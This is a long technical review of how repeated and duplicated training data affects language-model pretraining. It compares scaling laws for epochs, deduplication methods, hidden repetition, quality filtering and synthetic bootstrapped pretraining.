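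The penalty law also leads to different advice on using compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing epochs faster than parameters as compute grows. Lovelace and colleagues recommend the reverse once compute is plentiful, and they tested this by training the model that each law predicts is best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, that meant 950 million parameters and seven epochs under the discount law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under the penalty law. The larger model reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. This is good evidence for the penalty law, since the larger model was twice the size of any used in the fit.

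They trace the disagreement to the starting constants. Muennighoff and colleagues took A, B, E, α and β from another team's C4 runs, and those values explain only 71% of the variance in their own single-pass losses. Constants refitted to those single-pass runs explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount on surplus parameters nearly disappears, and the old law also yields larger recommended models.

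I don't think this settles the question for large corpora. Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their own advice, with 25 billion unique tokens and far more compute. A model with 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, and one with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs reached 2.376. This is only one pair of runs and the difference is small, but the corpus was at least 50 times larger than those on which Lovelace and colleagues tested their recommendations.

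### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong arrived at almost the same penalty without first fitting a law for fresh text. They subtracted the loss of each compute-matched baseline from the loss of the repeated run and found that the excess follows

excess loss = 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

The loss is in bits per byte, and N includes the embeddings, the parameters that store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Embeddings make up 53% of the smallest model and 15% of the largest, and without them, the excess loss from repetition seems to depend on model size in a further way. The formula explains 96% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) among the 113 repeated runs whose excess loss was large enough to measure.

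The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Since U = D/R, z also equals R(R − 1) divided by the number of tokens processed per parameter. At 20 tokens processed per parameter, four epochs give z = 0.6 and an excess loss of about 0.012, which fits the four-epoch rule, while 16 epochs give z = 12 and an excess loss of 0.29. At 300 tokens processed per parameter, the excess loss for 16 epochs is only 0.016.

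Chai and Xiong also define a critical epoch count, R_c, as the number of epochs at which η falls to one half. From their measured curves, they find

R_c ≈ 2.7(D/N)^0.24

The measured counts range from 4.0 to 5.3 epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and from 10.0 to 11.8 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The discount law with R* = 15.4 predicts a count of about 26 epochs for every model and corpus.

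D in this formula includes the repeats, which is awkward for someone who knows the size of the corpus and wants to choose R. Substituting D = RU and solving for R gives approximately

R_c ≈ 3.7(U/N)^0.32

A model with 5 unique tokens per parameter reaches the halfway point after about six epochs, and one with 20 after nine or ten.

Because η is an average, the critical count doesn't indicate which epoch is the last useful one. In the fitted results, the two happen to be close if the developer also chooses the best model size. For 500 million unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and R_c is also about 5.3. For other model sizes, the two can be far apart. On 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best at about 15 epochs and one with 2 billion at about four.

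When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The larger models in the first experiment needed fewer epochs because they had fewer unique tokens per parameter, and z rises as that ratio falls.

All these formulas use only counts of tokens, parameters and epochs, but the harm from repetition also depends on the order in which data is repeated and the type of text. When the same team repeated each portion of the corpus several times in a row instead of going through the whole corpus each time, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte with all the counts unchanged. In models with 59 million parameters, 16 epochs of GitHub code left the loss 0.16 above its lowest point, while 16 epochs of books caused no rise.

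Formulas with a penalty can also fail outside the range of the runs they were fitted to. Chai and Xiong combined the discount and the penalty in one law, fitted it to models of up to 511 million parameters, and predicted the results of models with 1 and 2 billion parameters fairly well. They then took a version fitted to all the model sizes and tested it on corpora 5 to 20 times smaller than those in the fit. It predicted that 12 epochs would beat one, but 12 epochs were worse in all four tests.

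### A ceiling that changes with the model and the corpus

Qin and colleagues keep the exponential discount but let its ceiling vary:

R* = K(U/N)^ρ · N^σ

The estimates for repetition are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, these values give an R* of about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million. Quadrupling the unique text for the larger model lowers its R* to about 2.2, but the total that repetition can add still more than doubles, because each pass covers four times as much text.

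The runs covered 14 to 600 million parameters, 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens and up to 64 epochs. Among nine possible forms for the discount, the one with a constant R* had a typical error of 0.028 in the logarithm of the loss, and the one with a variable R* had an error of 0.020. The improvement is real, but the exponents are not well determined, with a 95% interval for ρ from −0.71 to −0.15. The 15 worst-fitting of the 356 runs were all small, and removing them was enough to change σ from −0.63 to −0.41 and the data exponent β from 0.30 to 0.44.

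In terms of U and N alone, the fitted R* is proportional to U^−0.42 · N^0.01, so for a given corpus, model size barely affects the ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments above, in which larger models reached their best loss much sooner on the same text. The negative exponent on U also conflicts with the linear-regression analysis by Yan and colleagues, in which larger datasets can be repeated more.

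To test extrapolation, Qin and colleagues fitted the law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of larger models, up to 600 million parameters. The typical error was about 8%, which they regard as a successful transfer. That error is large for judging epochs, because four epochs and fresh text differed by only 0.5% in the runs behind the four-epoch rule. They also conclude that four epochs suit only models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and that larger models and corpora call for fewer. This conclusion extends the law well past the largest model they tested.

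### Does repetition work better when text is scarce or plentiful?

As tokens per parameter increase, η falls in the results of Qin and colleagues but rises in those of Chai and Xiong. At eight epochs, Chai and Xiong measured values of zero or less with 5 tokens processed per parameter and about 0.65 with 300. Qin and colleagues count only unique tokens, while Chai and Xiong include repeats, but this difference doesn't explain the conflict because the two counts are proportional at any given number of epochs.

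The table compares the laws by the number of epochs at which each gives η = 1/2 for a model with 300 million parameters. The columns use, in order, the constant R* of Muennighoff and colleagues, the variable R* of Qin and colleagues, the longer penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, and the critical count of Chai and Xiong.

| Unique tokens per parameter, U/N | Constant R* | Variable R* | Overfitting penalty | Critical count |
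|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 23 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 26 | 16 | 12 | 6 |
| 20 | 26 | 9 | 15 | 10 |

The two laws make nearly the same prediction at 20 unique tokens per parameter. They differ on small corpora, where one predicts that repeats lose half their value after 23 epochs and the other after five. An explanation of the difference should therefore account for what happens when text is scarce.

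One possible explanation for the conflict is the method of measurement. When Chai and Xiong inverted a fitted law instead of reading measured curves, the rising trend disappeared (see the previous section), but it did not become a falling trend. The method therefore explains at most half of the conflict.

Weight decay, which only Qin and colleagues used, at values up to 1.6, is a better candidate. Overfitting is worst when a model has little text for its size, so tuning weight decay should raise η most where the teams disagree. But it may not be enough to reverse the trend. In the standard runs of Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty for repeating shrinks with corpus size as U^−0.85 and the data term as U^−0.43. The penalty falls faster than the gain from fresh text, so repeats become more valuable as the corpus grows. The same is true with strong weight decay, where the exponents are −1.42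 and −0.53. However, these runs used a fixed weight decay, and no corpus in their repeated runs exceeded 800 million tokens, so the lower rows of the table extrapolate their law.

The range of the experiments explains little, because both teams trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters and their ranges of tokens per parameter overlap widely.

Another possibility is that the shortest single-pass runs of Qin and colleagues were poorly trained. Each update used 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, so one pass over their smallest corpus, of 30 million tokens, allowed only about 14 updates. Their settings also include a warm-up of 1 billion tokens, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak. If the small runs used the same warm-up, a single pass over a small corpus ended before that peak. Further epochs would then have helped partly by giving the model enough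 time to train, and repetition would have looked most valuable on the smallest corpora. This is a conjecture based on the published settings, and no one seems to have tested it.

The evidence favours a rising value for recipes with little or no weight decay, since results from two teams with different corpora and methods suggest it. The question is still open for carefully tuned recipes. Settling it would require measuring a single-pass curve with the training settings tuned separately for every run, including the short ones.

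### When only part of the text repeats

The laws so far assume a model repeats its whole corpus. A developer with a little German text and a lot of English would normally mix the two and repeat only the German. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 runs that studied this case, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, scientific papers, Wikipedia or a selection of high-quality web pages.

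Let U be the unique tokens of scarce text, D all the tokens processed and h the share of D that comes from the scarce text. The model then makes R = hD/U passes over it. Sedova and colleagues apply the exponential discount to the scarce text only, with their own constant r₁, and add the generic text at full value:

T = U[1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(R−1)/r₁))]

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τT

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

L is the loss on the scarce kind of text, τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a generic one, and γh adjusts for the share itself. A version for several model sizes adds a term for the number of parameters, N, and makes the data term grow with N, because larger models overfit the scarce text sooner.

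In these experiments, the number of passes that gave the lowest loss grew with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German in the training mix was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. Sedova and colleagues contrast the 15 to 20 passes with the four-epoch rule and conclude that mixing allows far more repetition. The comparison is not quite fair, because 15 to 20 is the best number of passes, while the rule gives the number up to which repeated text stays almost as good as fresh text. Models trained on only one repeated corpus also often do best well beyond four epochs.

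Chai and Xiong provide better evidence that diluting repeated text with fresh text helps. They compared partly repeated training with entirely fresh training at equal compute. Their formula for whole-corpus repetition, scaled down to the repeated share, overestimated the harm from repetition by a factor of about four. Mixing in fresh text therefore makes the repeats less harmful, although every mixture was still worse than using only fresh text.

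The mixture law predicts losses later in training fairly well. When fitted to the first half of each German run, it explained 95% of the variance in the second half, with extra weight on heavily repeated runs. Its recommendations are less exact, and a developer following them would waste a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture found by experiment. Counting every repeated token as fresh would waste 88%, and applying one discount to all the text would waste 47%.

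The law also has the discount's main weakness. For any fixed h below 1, further training always increases D_eff and so lowers the predicted loss. But in the runs with a high share of German, the loss on German text fell at first and then rose sharply.

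## How much unique data does a corpus hold before anyone repeats it on purpose?

The formulas for the value of repeated passes all take U, the number of unique tokens, as given. But web text already contains many copies before a developer chooses how many epochs to train for. Someone therefore has to measure U, and the result depends on what they count as a copy.

The team behind *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing training corpora, examined public web corpora whose makers had already removed duplicates. They applied one more method, MinHash, to each corpus as a whole and counted how many further documents it would remove:

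| Corpus | Documents | What the makers had already removed | Further documents MinHash would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.2 billion | Near copies, in 100 separate parts | 85% |
| RefinedWeb, rebuilt by the team | 2.0 billion | Near copies and repeated passages, in 16 separate parts | 45% |
| Dolma v1, without empty documents | 4.6 billion | Exact copies | 36% |
| RefinedWeb, official release | 968 million | Near copies and repeated passages | 0% |

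By this test, DCLM-Baseline holds only about 480 million distinct documents. The differences come from which method the makers used and whether they compared the whole corpus or only parts of it.

### Exact copies and near copies

The simplest method computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical texts, and keeps one document per hash. *K2-V2* (2025), a paper on an open language model, reports removing about 17% of documents this way, which left 40.2 billion. Two pages that differ only in their date have different hashes, so this method keeps both.

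MinHash finds near copies. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and defines the similarity s of two documents as the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long. Instead, the program hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals s. The program repeats this with many hash functions and arranges the results in b groups of r values. Two documents count as a match if they agree on every value in at least one group, which happens with probability

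1 − (1 − s^r)^b

*DataComp-LM* used 14 groups of 9 values, which catches 87% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, used 20 groups of 20, which catches only 21% of such pairs. Both procedures can correctly be described as removing near copies with MinHash, but they would give different values of U for the same corpus.

Many developers add further steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes checking each candidate pair by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) removes exact copies, then near copies, and finally passages that recur in otherwise different documents, such as website boilerplate. The last two steps reduced the corpus from 12.7 billion to 9.7 billion documents.

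To save time and memory, developers often split a corpus and deduplicate each part separately. If they split it at random into 16 parts, two copies of a document land in the same part only one time in 16, so most pairs survive. The makers of FineWeb, the web corpus that Lovelace and colleagues used, deduplicated each snapshot of the web separately, and *ManufactuBERT* notes that many duplicates remain. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deduplicated across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl and reduced 15 trillion English tokens to 3.7 trillion.

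Leftover copies probably had little effect on the small experiments behind the formulas for repetition. Suppose a document has one copy elsewhere in a large corpus. If a researcher draws a random 0.1% of the corpus and gets that document, the chance of also getting its copy is only one in a thousand, whereas a full training run includes both. A formula fitted to small samples can therefore use an accurate U in the experiments and still predict too low a loss for the full run, because the nominal U of the full corpus counts copies as unique data.

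*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes a corpus of the size that developers now use. The Marin project, which trains language models in the open, built it from 152 open datasets that together contained 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication across all the datasets removed 2.33 billion documents (12%) and 2.13 trillion tokens (8%). The team then removed documents that shared 13-word passages with benchmark tests, which eliminated another 13.66 billion tokens and left about 23.1 trillion.

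The 8% is far below the 75% that Liu and colleagues removed, probably in part because the makers of Marin's largest sources had already deduplicated them. The lower figure doesn't show that the web contains little repetition.

Both projects allow for some repetition in a corpus. *K2-V2* describes control over repetition as the most important benefit of removing near copies. In a raw crawl, the number of copies depends on how people publish, and the largest groups of near copies are usually legal templates such as terms and conditions. Once the near copies are removed, developers can decide which text is worth training on several times. Held likewise considers some documents worth repeating many times, and the Marin team ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to decide how often to sample each kind of text.

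### A corpus that was nine-tenths repetition or formatting

Text written by a model can contain far more repetition than web text. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) examines a program that used a language model to extract diagnoses, medications, questions and answers from 167,034 patient case reports. The program produced 2.51 billion tokens, of which 272.6 million, or 10.9%, were unique.

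Most of the repetition came from the program rather than the model's writing. The program attached the text of the case report to many of the items it extracted, so one patient's output contained 42.8 copies of the report on average, and these copies made up 67.5% of all tokens. The rest of the repetition consisted of passages that the model had written more than once (11.9% of tokens) and identifiers and other formatting (9.7%). When Lazem and Teahan searched a sample of the model's writing for near copies as well as exact ones, the unique share fell only from 57.8% to 56.3%, so nearly all the repetition they could detect was word for word.

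The 272.6 million unique tokens also include one copy of each original report. Without those, the model's own new text comes to 168.5 million tokens, less than 7% of the output. Even this overstates the new content, because 48.3 million of those tokens are summaries, one per patient. The summaries rarely repeat one another's wording, but each one mostly restates a report already in the corpus.

The repetition also affected training. A clinical model trained on the deduplicated corpus recognised diseases better than one trained for the same number of tokens on the raw output.

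### Texts that say the same thing

To find texts with the same meaning in different words, researchers use an embedding model, which represents each document as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to documents with similar meanings. SemDeDup, a common method, sorts the documents into clusters and removes any document that lies closer than a chosen distance to another in its cluster. *CuraWeb* (2026) found that the same similarity score stands for quite different degrees of likeness in different embedding models, so the chosen distance has no fixed meaning.

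Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, use a graded count instead of a cut-off. They suppose that every document expresses some meaning, and that w is the share of the documents that express a particular one. If someone draws two documents at random, the probability that they have the same meaning is the sum of the squared shares, Σw². The effective number of meanings is its inverse:

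K_eff = 1/Σw²

Suppose a corpus of ten documents covers five topics with two documents each. Each topic's share is 0.2, the squared shares add up to 0.2, and K_eff = 5. If six documents cover the first topic and one document covers each of the others, the sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, and K_eff = 2.5. The corpus still has five topics, but it is only as varied as a corpus with 2.5 equally common topics.

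K_eff can mislead readers who mistake it for an estimate of equivalent unique data. If we add copies of a single legal notice to a million different documents until the copies make up 1% of the corpus, K_eff drops from a million to about 9,900, because the square of the one large share dominates the sum. A model trained on this corpus would still see nearly a million different documents. The measure works better when no single text is very common, which is also the condition under which Kazdan and colleagues estimate it from real corpora.

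### Is the same corpus more redundant for a more capable model?

Two translations of one article share no wording, so a model that only tracks words learns something different from each. A model that represents meaning may learn much the same from both. Kazdan and colleagues describe this with a number ρ between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in what documents teach the model that depends on their meaning and not their wording. In their theory, n documents are worth

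n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K_eff)

independent ones. With a million documents and a K_eff of a million, n_eff is about 909,000 if ρ is 0.1 and 667,000 if ρ is 0.5. However many documents follow, n_eff cannot exceed K_eff/ρ. If ρ rises as models improve, the same corpus is worth less to a better model.

To test whether it rises, they took 1,000 educational web texts and altered each one by translating it into Chinese, French or German, dropping words, swapping characters or changing the capitalization. For a range of models, they calculated each text's gradient, which is the direction in which training on the text would push the model's parameters. They compared this gradient with those of the text's altered versions and of unrelated English texts.

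In weak models, a text and its translation often moved the parameters in directions no more similar than those of the text and an unrelated English text. In stronger models, the directions for a text and its translation were clearly more similar. This similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps. This is direct evidence that better models treat a text and its translation more alike.

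It is harder to show that this makes large corpora less useful. Kazdan and colleagues also embedded about 190 million documents and measured each one's similarity to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose steadily with sample size up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond ten million. They attribute the acceleration to a growing number of texts with the same meaning. However, leftover near copies would produce the same pattern, because a small sample rarely contains both members of a pair, so the similarity curve alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

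To measure the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. These models were too small to recognise texts with the same meaning, so the team used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. The small pools did little harm to the small models and much more to the larger ones. However, each model processed tokens in proportion to its size, so a model ten times larger made ten times as many passes over the same pool, which would have raised the loss even if ρ had stayed the same. The team found that the harm grew faster than the ratio of tokens to pool size would explain, and they attribute the excess to ρ. But identical documents have identical gradients in any model, so runs with exact copies are weak evidence for that. Nobody has yet shown that paraphrases or translations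 in a training corpus harm a large model as exact copies do.

### What hidden repetition costs

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small amount of exact repetition can harm a model. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small set of documents that appeared many times. When that set was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than a normally trained one with 340 million.

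The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise a tiny set using little of its capacity, and does not memorise a large set that it sees only a few times. In between, they think, the model can memorise the set but uses much of its capacity to do so. The worst results came at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits this explanation.

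Average loss also understated the damage to models' ability to copy text. The team tested this ability by giving models a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, models copied as badly as models a third of their size trained without repeated data, while their loss on ordinary text matched that of a model at most 15% smaller.

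Because every model in this study had 100 billion tokens, the small models trained on far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan et al., 2026) reran the experiment with token budgets that grow with model size. It trained six model sizes from 34 to 344 million parameters, mostly on about 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. Again, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated set, which was repeated up to 20,000 times. The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for the smallest model, with a repeated set of 50,000 tokens, and about 155 for the largest, with a repeated set of 4.5 million tokens.

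At 20 tokens per parameter and the most harmful number of repeats, repetition wasted 19% of the smallest model's training compute and 33% of the largest model's. This wasted share is called the compute-equivalent loss.

These shares are large enough to show that the repeated text harmed the models. If it had taught them nothing, each run would have matched one with 10% fewer tokens, which at this ratio of tokens to parameters is equivalent to losing about 10% of the compute. If we treat lost compute as lost text, which is roughly right near the optimal ratio, each repeated token cancelled the benefit of about one fresh token in the smallest model (a token value η of about −1) and about two in the largest (η of about −2).

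Whether repetition harms larger models more depends on whether the harm is measured in loss or compute. On the team's fitted curve, the worst repetition raised the loss by about 0.17 in the smallest model and 0.08 in the largest. Making up the larger model's smaller rise takes more compute because its loss curve is flatter. Chai and Xiong also found that the rise in loss was smaller in larger models. They trained at 20 tokens per parameter, with half of the training text drawn from a set that the models saw eight times. This repetition raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and 0.022 at 1.2 billion. The two studies therefore agree about the losses, but they can seem to disagree about model size if one result is given in compute and the other in loss.

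The percentages are approximate, since Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve with three constants to only six runs. They are more confident in the peak at intermediate repeats. They found that the worst number of repeats falls almost in proportion to model size. Extended to 7 billion parameters, their formula gives about eight repeats, which ordinary web duplicates could easily reach. This is a long extrapolation, and the formula must fail for very large models, where it gives fewer than one repeat.

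### Order, concentration and type of text

The counts N, U and R do not determine the harm from repetition, because the order of the data also matters. Chai and Xiong trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on 1 billion unique tokens. Repeating each portion several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while only reshuffling the portions in each epoch changed it by less than 0.01.

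Researchers often compare a model's loss on new text with its loss on text it has trained on, and take a large gap as a sign of memorisation. This comparison did not reveal the harm from consecutive repetition, which raised the loss on new text considerably but almost closed the gap.

The order of the records matters for corpora like the clinical one, where dozens of copies of a report belong to the same patient. A training program that read the records in the order the pipeline wrote them would process the copies close together. Shuffling the records first would avoid that without changing U or D.

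Chai and Xiong used paired runs to compare two ways of filling a training budget, both with 75% distinct text and 25% repeats. In the first, half of the tokens came from a set that the model saw twice, and in the second, a third came from a set that it saw four times. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents raised the loss by only about 0.004 bits per byte. Neither repeat count is near those at which Chudnovsky and colleagues found the worst damage, so the result is weak evidence about more extreme concentration.

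The type of text matters more. Chai and Xiong trained separate models on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources, including the code and books that differed so much after 16 epochs. Every model improved for at least four epochs. By 16 epochs, the loss had risen most for the sources with the lowest entropy, where a few common tokens make up much of the text. GitHub code had the lowest entropy. The correlation between entropy and the rise in loss was strong (−0.89), but it rests on only seven sources. In another set of runs, with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, 12 epochs of web text gave a lower loss than one epoch at every model size, while 12 epochs of code gave a loss 0.16 to 0.25 higher than one. Developers therefore cannot repeat a billion tokens of code as often as a billion tokens of web text, even though both have the same U.

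### Good text again, or worse text for the first time?

Developers who keep only the best documents reduce U and have to repeat the rest sooner. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini et al., 2024) studied this trade-off with models that match images with captions. It compared training on all of a set of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the 10% that a standard filter ranked highest. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave 7.5% higher average accuracy. After about 450 million, when the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered data was better.

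Their law describes the error after n examples as a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a larger magnitude means more useful data. The best tenth of the pairs had b = −0.18 and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. With repetition, b shrinks towards zero:

b after k earlier passes = b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Here τ is the number of passes after which the data is half as useful. After four epochs, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass. Goyal and colleagues concluded that no single effective number of examples can describe data of mixed quality, because the exponent itself changes. Their numbers should not be applied to text, because the models they studied learn by comparing pairs with each other, so doubling the data quadruples the possible comparisons.

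Liu and colleagues found that a single number works well for text. They ranked web documents by quality and divided them into six groups, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%. If U_d is the number of unique tokens from group d and R_d the number of passes over them, the information that the model takes in is

information = Σ f_d · U_d · log D · (1 − e^(−λR_d / log D))

The constant λ grows with model size, so larger models get more from the first pass and less from later ones. The quality weight f_d is e^(−0.922d), with d = 0 for the top group, so a token in each group carries about 40% as much information as one in the group above. By this estimate, a token from the top 5% carries as much information as about 40 tokens from the fifth group. The loss falls as a power of the information.

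The researchers fitted the law to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and tested it on models of up to 7 billion and on new mixtures. The average error in the loss was 0.15% and the largest 0.96%. The law is accurate enough to forecast a loss but less reliable for choosing between similar mixtures, since the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76 for 25 new mixtures at one model size. The weights also depend on the five benchmarks the team used to measure the loss, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Text that ranks low for those purposes might be worth more for others.

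For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens from a corpus of the same size, the mixture recommended under the law makes about ten passes over the top 5% of the text and three over the next 15%, and uses almost none of the rest. With a trillion training tokens, it makes about 16 passes over the top group, five over the second and two over the third. Both mixtures may repeat the top group too often, because the sampling scheme requires each group's share of the training text to be at least as large as that of the group below it. The top two shares are almost equal in both mixtures, so the search might well have chosen fewer passes over the best text without that rule.

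## What does comparison with a model given more unique data show?

Researchers who have already used all the available text can't test how much more text would have helped, so they simulate a shortage. They apply the method under test to a small random part of a large corpus and train a second model, the oracle, on far more of the corpus. A third model, the repetition baseline, is trained repeatedly on the small part. The oracle's improvement over the baseline measures the benefit of the additional text. The recovery ratio is the method's improvement over the baseline divided by the oracle's.

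### What has to be equal

The lead measures the value of new text only if the models differ in nothing else. They need the same number of parameters and must process the same number of tokens, since a larger model or a longer run improves the result without any new text. Each needs a learning-rate schedule that ends when its run ends. The small part must be a random sample of the same deduplicated source. If it were cleaner than the rest, the comparison would mix the effects of quality and quantity.

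A larger model can recover part of the benefit of more unique data, as one run in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper's oracle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion unique tokens, scored an average of 5.54 percentage points higher on question-answering tests than the same model trained on 10 billion tokens repeated 20 times. Increasing the model size to 6 billion parameters, with the same repeated data and training method, raised the score by 2.69 points, or 49% of the oracle's lead.

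The oracle is an upper bound only for learning from more text of the same kind with the same recipe. A method can beat it by using something the hidden text lacks, such as the knowledge of a stronger model that wrote the synthetic text. A recovery ratio of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the method has extracted everything from the small part. Nobody can run the experiment at the scale where developers have run out of text, because training the oracle requires more text than the method is given.

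### How Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining works

Yang and colleagues start from the observation that documents are related to one another. A research paper and the code that implements it have a common subject, as do a novel and its screenplay. Ordinary training, which predicts the tokens of one document at a time, makes little use of such relations. Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (SBP) tries to use them in three steps:

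1. **Find pairs.** For every document in the small corpus, a search program uses an embedding model to find the 200 others closest to it in meaning. The team keeps pairs with a similarity above 0.75 and discards those that share a 13-token passage, which are probably copies.
2. **Train a writer.** The team takes the model already trained on the small corpus and trains it further to predict the second document of a pair from the first.
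3. **Write new text.** The writer receives randomly chosen documents from the corpus and produces a new document for each. A final model then trains from scratch on the real and synthetic text together.

Given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the writer produced an essay on espresso machines in one attempt and a comparison with New York's coffee scene in another. Yang and colleagues explain this with a hidden concept c that both documents of a pair express:

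P(d₂|d₁) = ∫ P(d₂|c) P(c|d₁) dc

To predict the second document, d₂, the writer must infer the concept from the first, d₁, and then write something else about it. As evidence of this, another writer trained on random pairs produced output with an average similarity of only 0.32 to the source document, compared with 0.66 for the normal writer. This shows that the normal pairs taught the writer to stay on the subject, but it doesn't measure how much the final model gains from that.

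No stronger model writes any of the text, so the text can't pass on a teacher's knowledge. Outside knowledge could still enter through the embedding model that finds the pairs, because it was trained on other data. Yang and colleagues say that an ideal version of the method would do without that model.

### The three experiments

The 2025 version of the study has two experiments, both on models with 3 billion parameters. The version that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented at the ICLR conference adds a third, on models with 6 billion. Nobody outside the team seems to have published a replication or a reply.

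All the text came from a deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline. Further cleaning and the removal of long documents left 482 billion tokens, and the team randomly sampled every smaller corpus from these. All models within an experiment processed the same number of tokens with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. Token counts in the table are in billions.

| | 3B model, 200 billion tokens | 3B model, 1 trillion tokens | 6B model, 1 trillion tokens |
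|---|---|---|---|
| Unique real tokens for baseline and SBP | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Passes over them in the baseline | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Synthetic tokens for SBP, each used once | 75 | 125 | 250 |
| Passes over the real tokens with SBP | 12.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Unique tokens for the oracle | 200 | 482 | 482 |
| Passes over them by the oracle | 1 | about 2 | about 2 |

The study describes the oracle as having 20 times more unique data, but this is true only of the first experiment. For the other two, the team did not have a trillion unique tokens, so they trained the oracle on 482 billion tokens twice, which is about 10 times as much unique text as the baseline had. To justify repeating the data, they trained one 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over 200 billion tokens and another for one pass over 400 billion. The perplexities were almost the same, at 4.55 and 4.54 on web text.

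In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues report that SBP recovered roughly 43% of the oracle's improvement in question-answering accuracy. The ratio was 42% in the first experiment and 49% in the second, and dividing the summed gains from both gives 43%. For the 6-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 58%, which the 2026 abstract rounds to "up to 60%".

### The answer depends on the test

The average covers six question-answering tests. The team also measured perplexity on three texts: OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages; LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages; and questions with their answers from MMLU, a broad set of exams. Each cell below gives SBP's improvement over the baseline, the oracle's improvement and the recovery ratio. A decrease in perplexity counts as an improvement.

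| Test | 3B, 200 billion | 3B, 1 trillion | 6B, 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText2 (perplexity) | 0.53 / 1.02 = 52% | 0.02 / 0.12 = 17% | 0.06 / 0.21 = 29% |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 0.85 / 1.86 = 46% | 0.03 / 0.22 = 14% | 0.06 / 0.25 = 24% |
| MMLU (perplexity) | 0.36 / 0.51 = 71% | 0.06 / 0.05 = 120% | 0.08 / 0.13 = 62% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.28 / 2.82 = 45% | 1.62 / 3.84 = 42% | 0.77 / 0.17 = 453% |
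| ARC-Easy | 2.65 / 4.29 = 62% | 0.42 / 2.11 = 20% | 0.51 / 0.85 = 60% |
| SciQ | 1.00 / 2.40 = 42% | 0.80 / 0.50 = 160% | 1.90 / 1.80 = 106% |
| Winogrande | 1.90 / 5.53 = 34% | 1.42 / 2.92 = 49% | 0.47 / 2.36 = 20% |
| TriviaQA | 3.36 / 7.37 = 46% | 0.25 / 0.59 = 42% | 0.49 / 3.19 = 15% |
| WebQS | 3.74 / 10.83 = 35% | 0.54 / 0.44 = 123% | 3.79 / 5.22 = 73% |
| Average accuracy | 2.32 / 5.54 = 42% | 0.84 / 1.73 = 49% | 1.32 / 2.26 = 58% |

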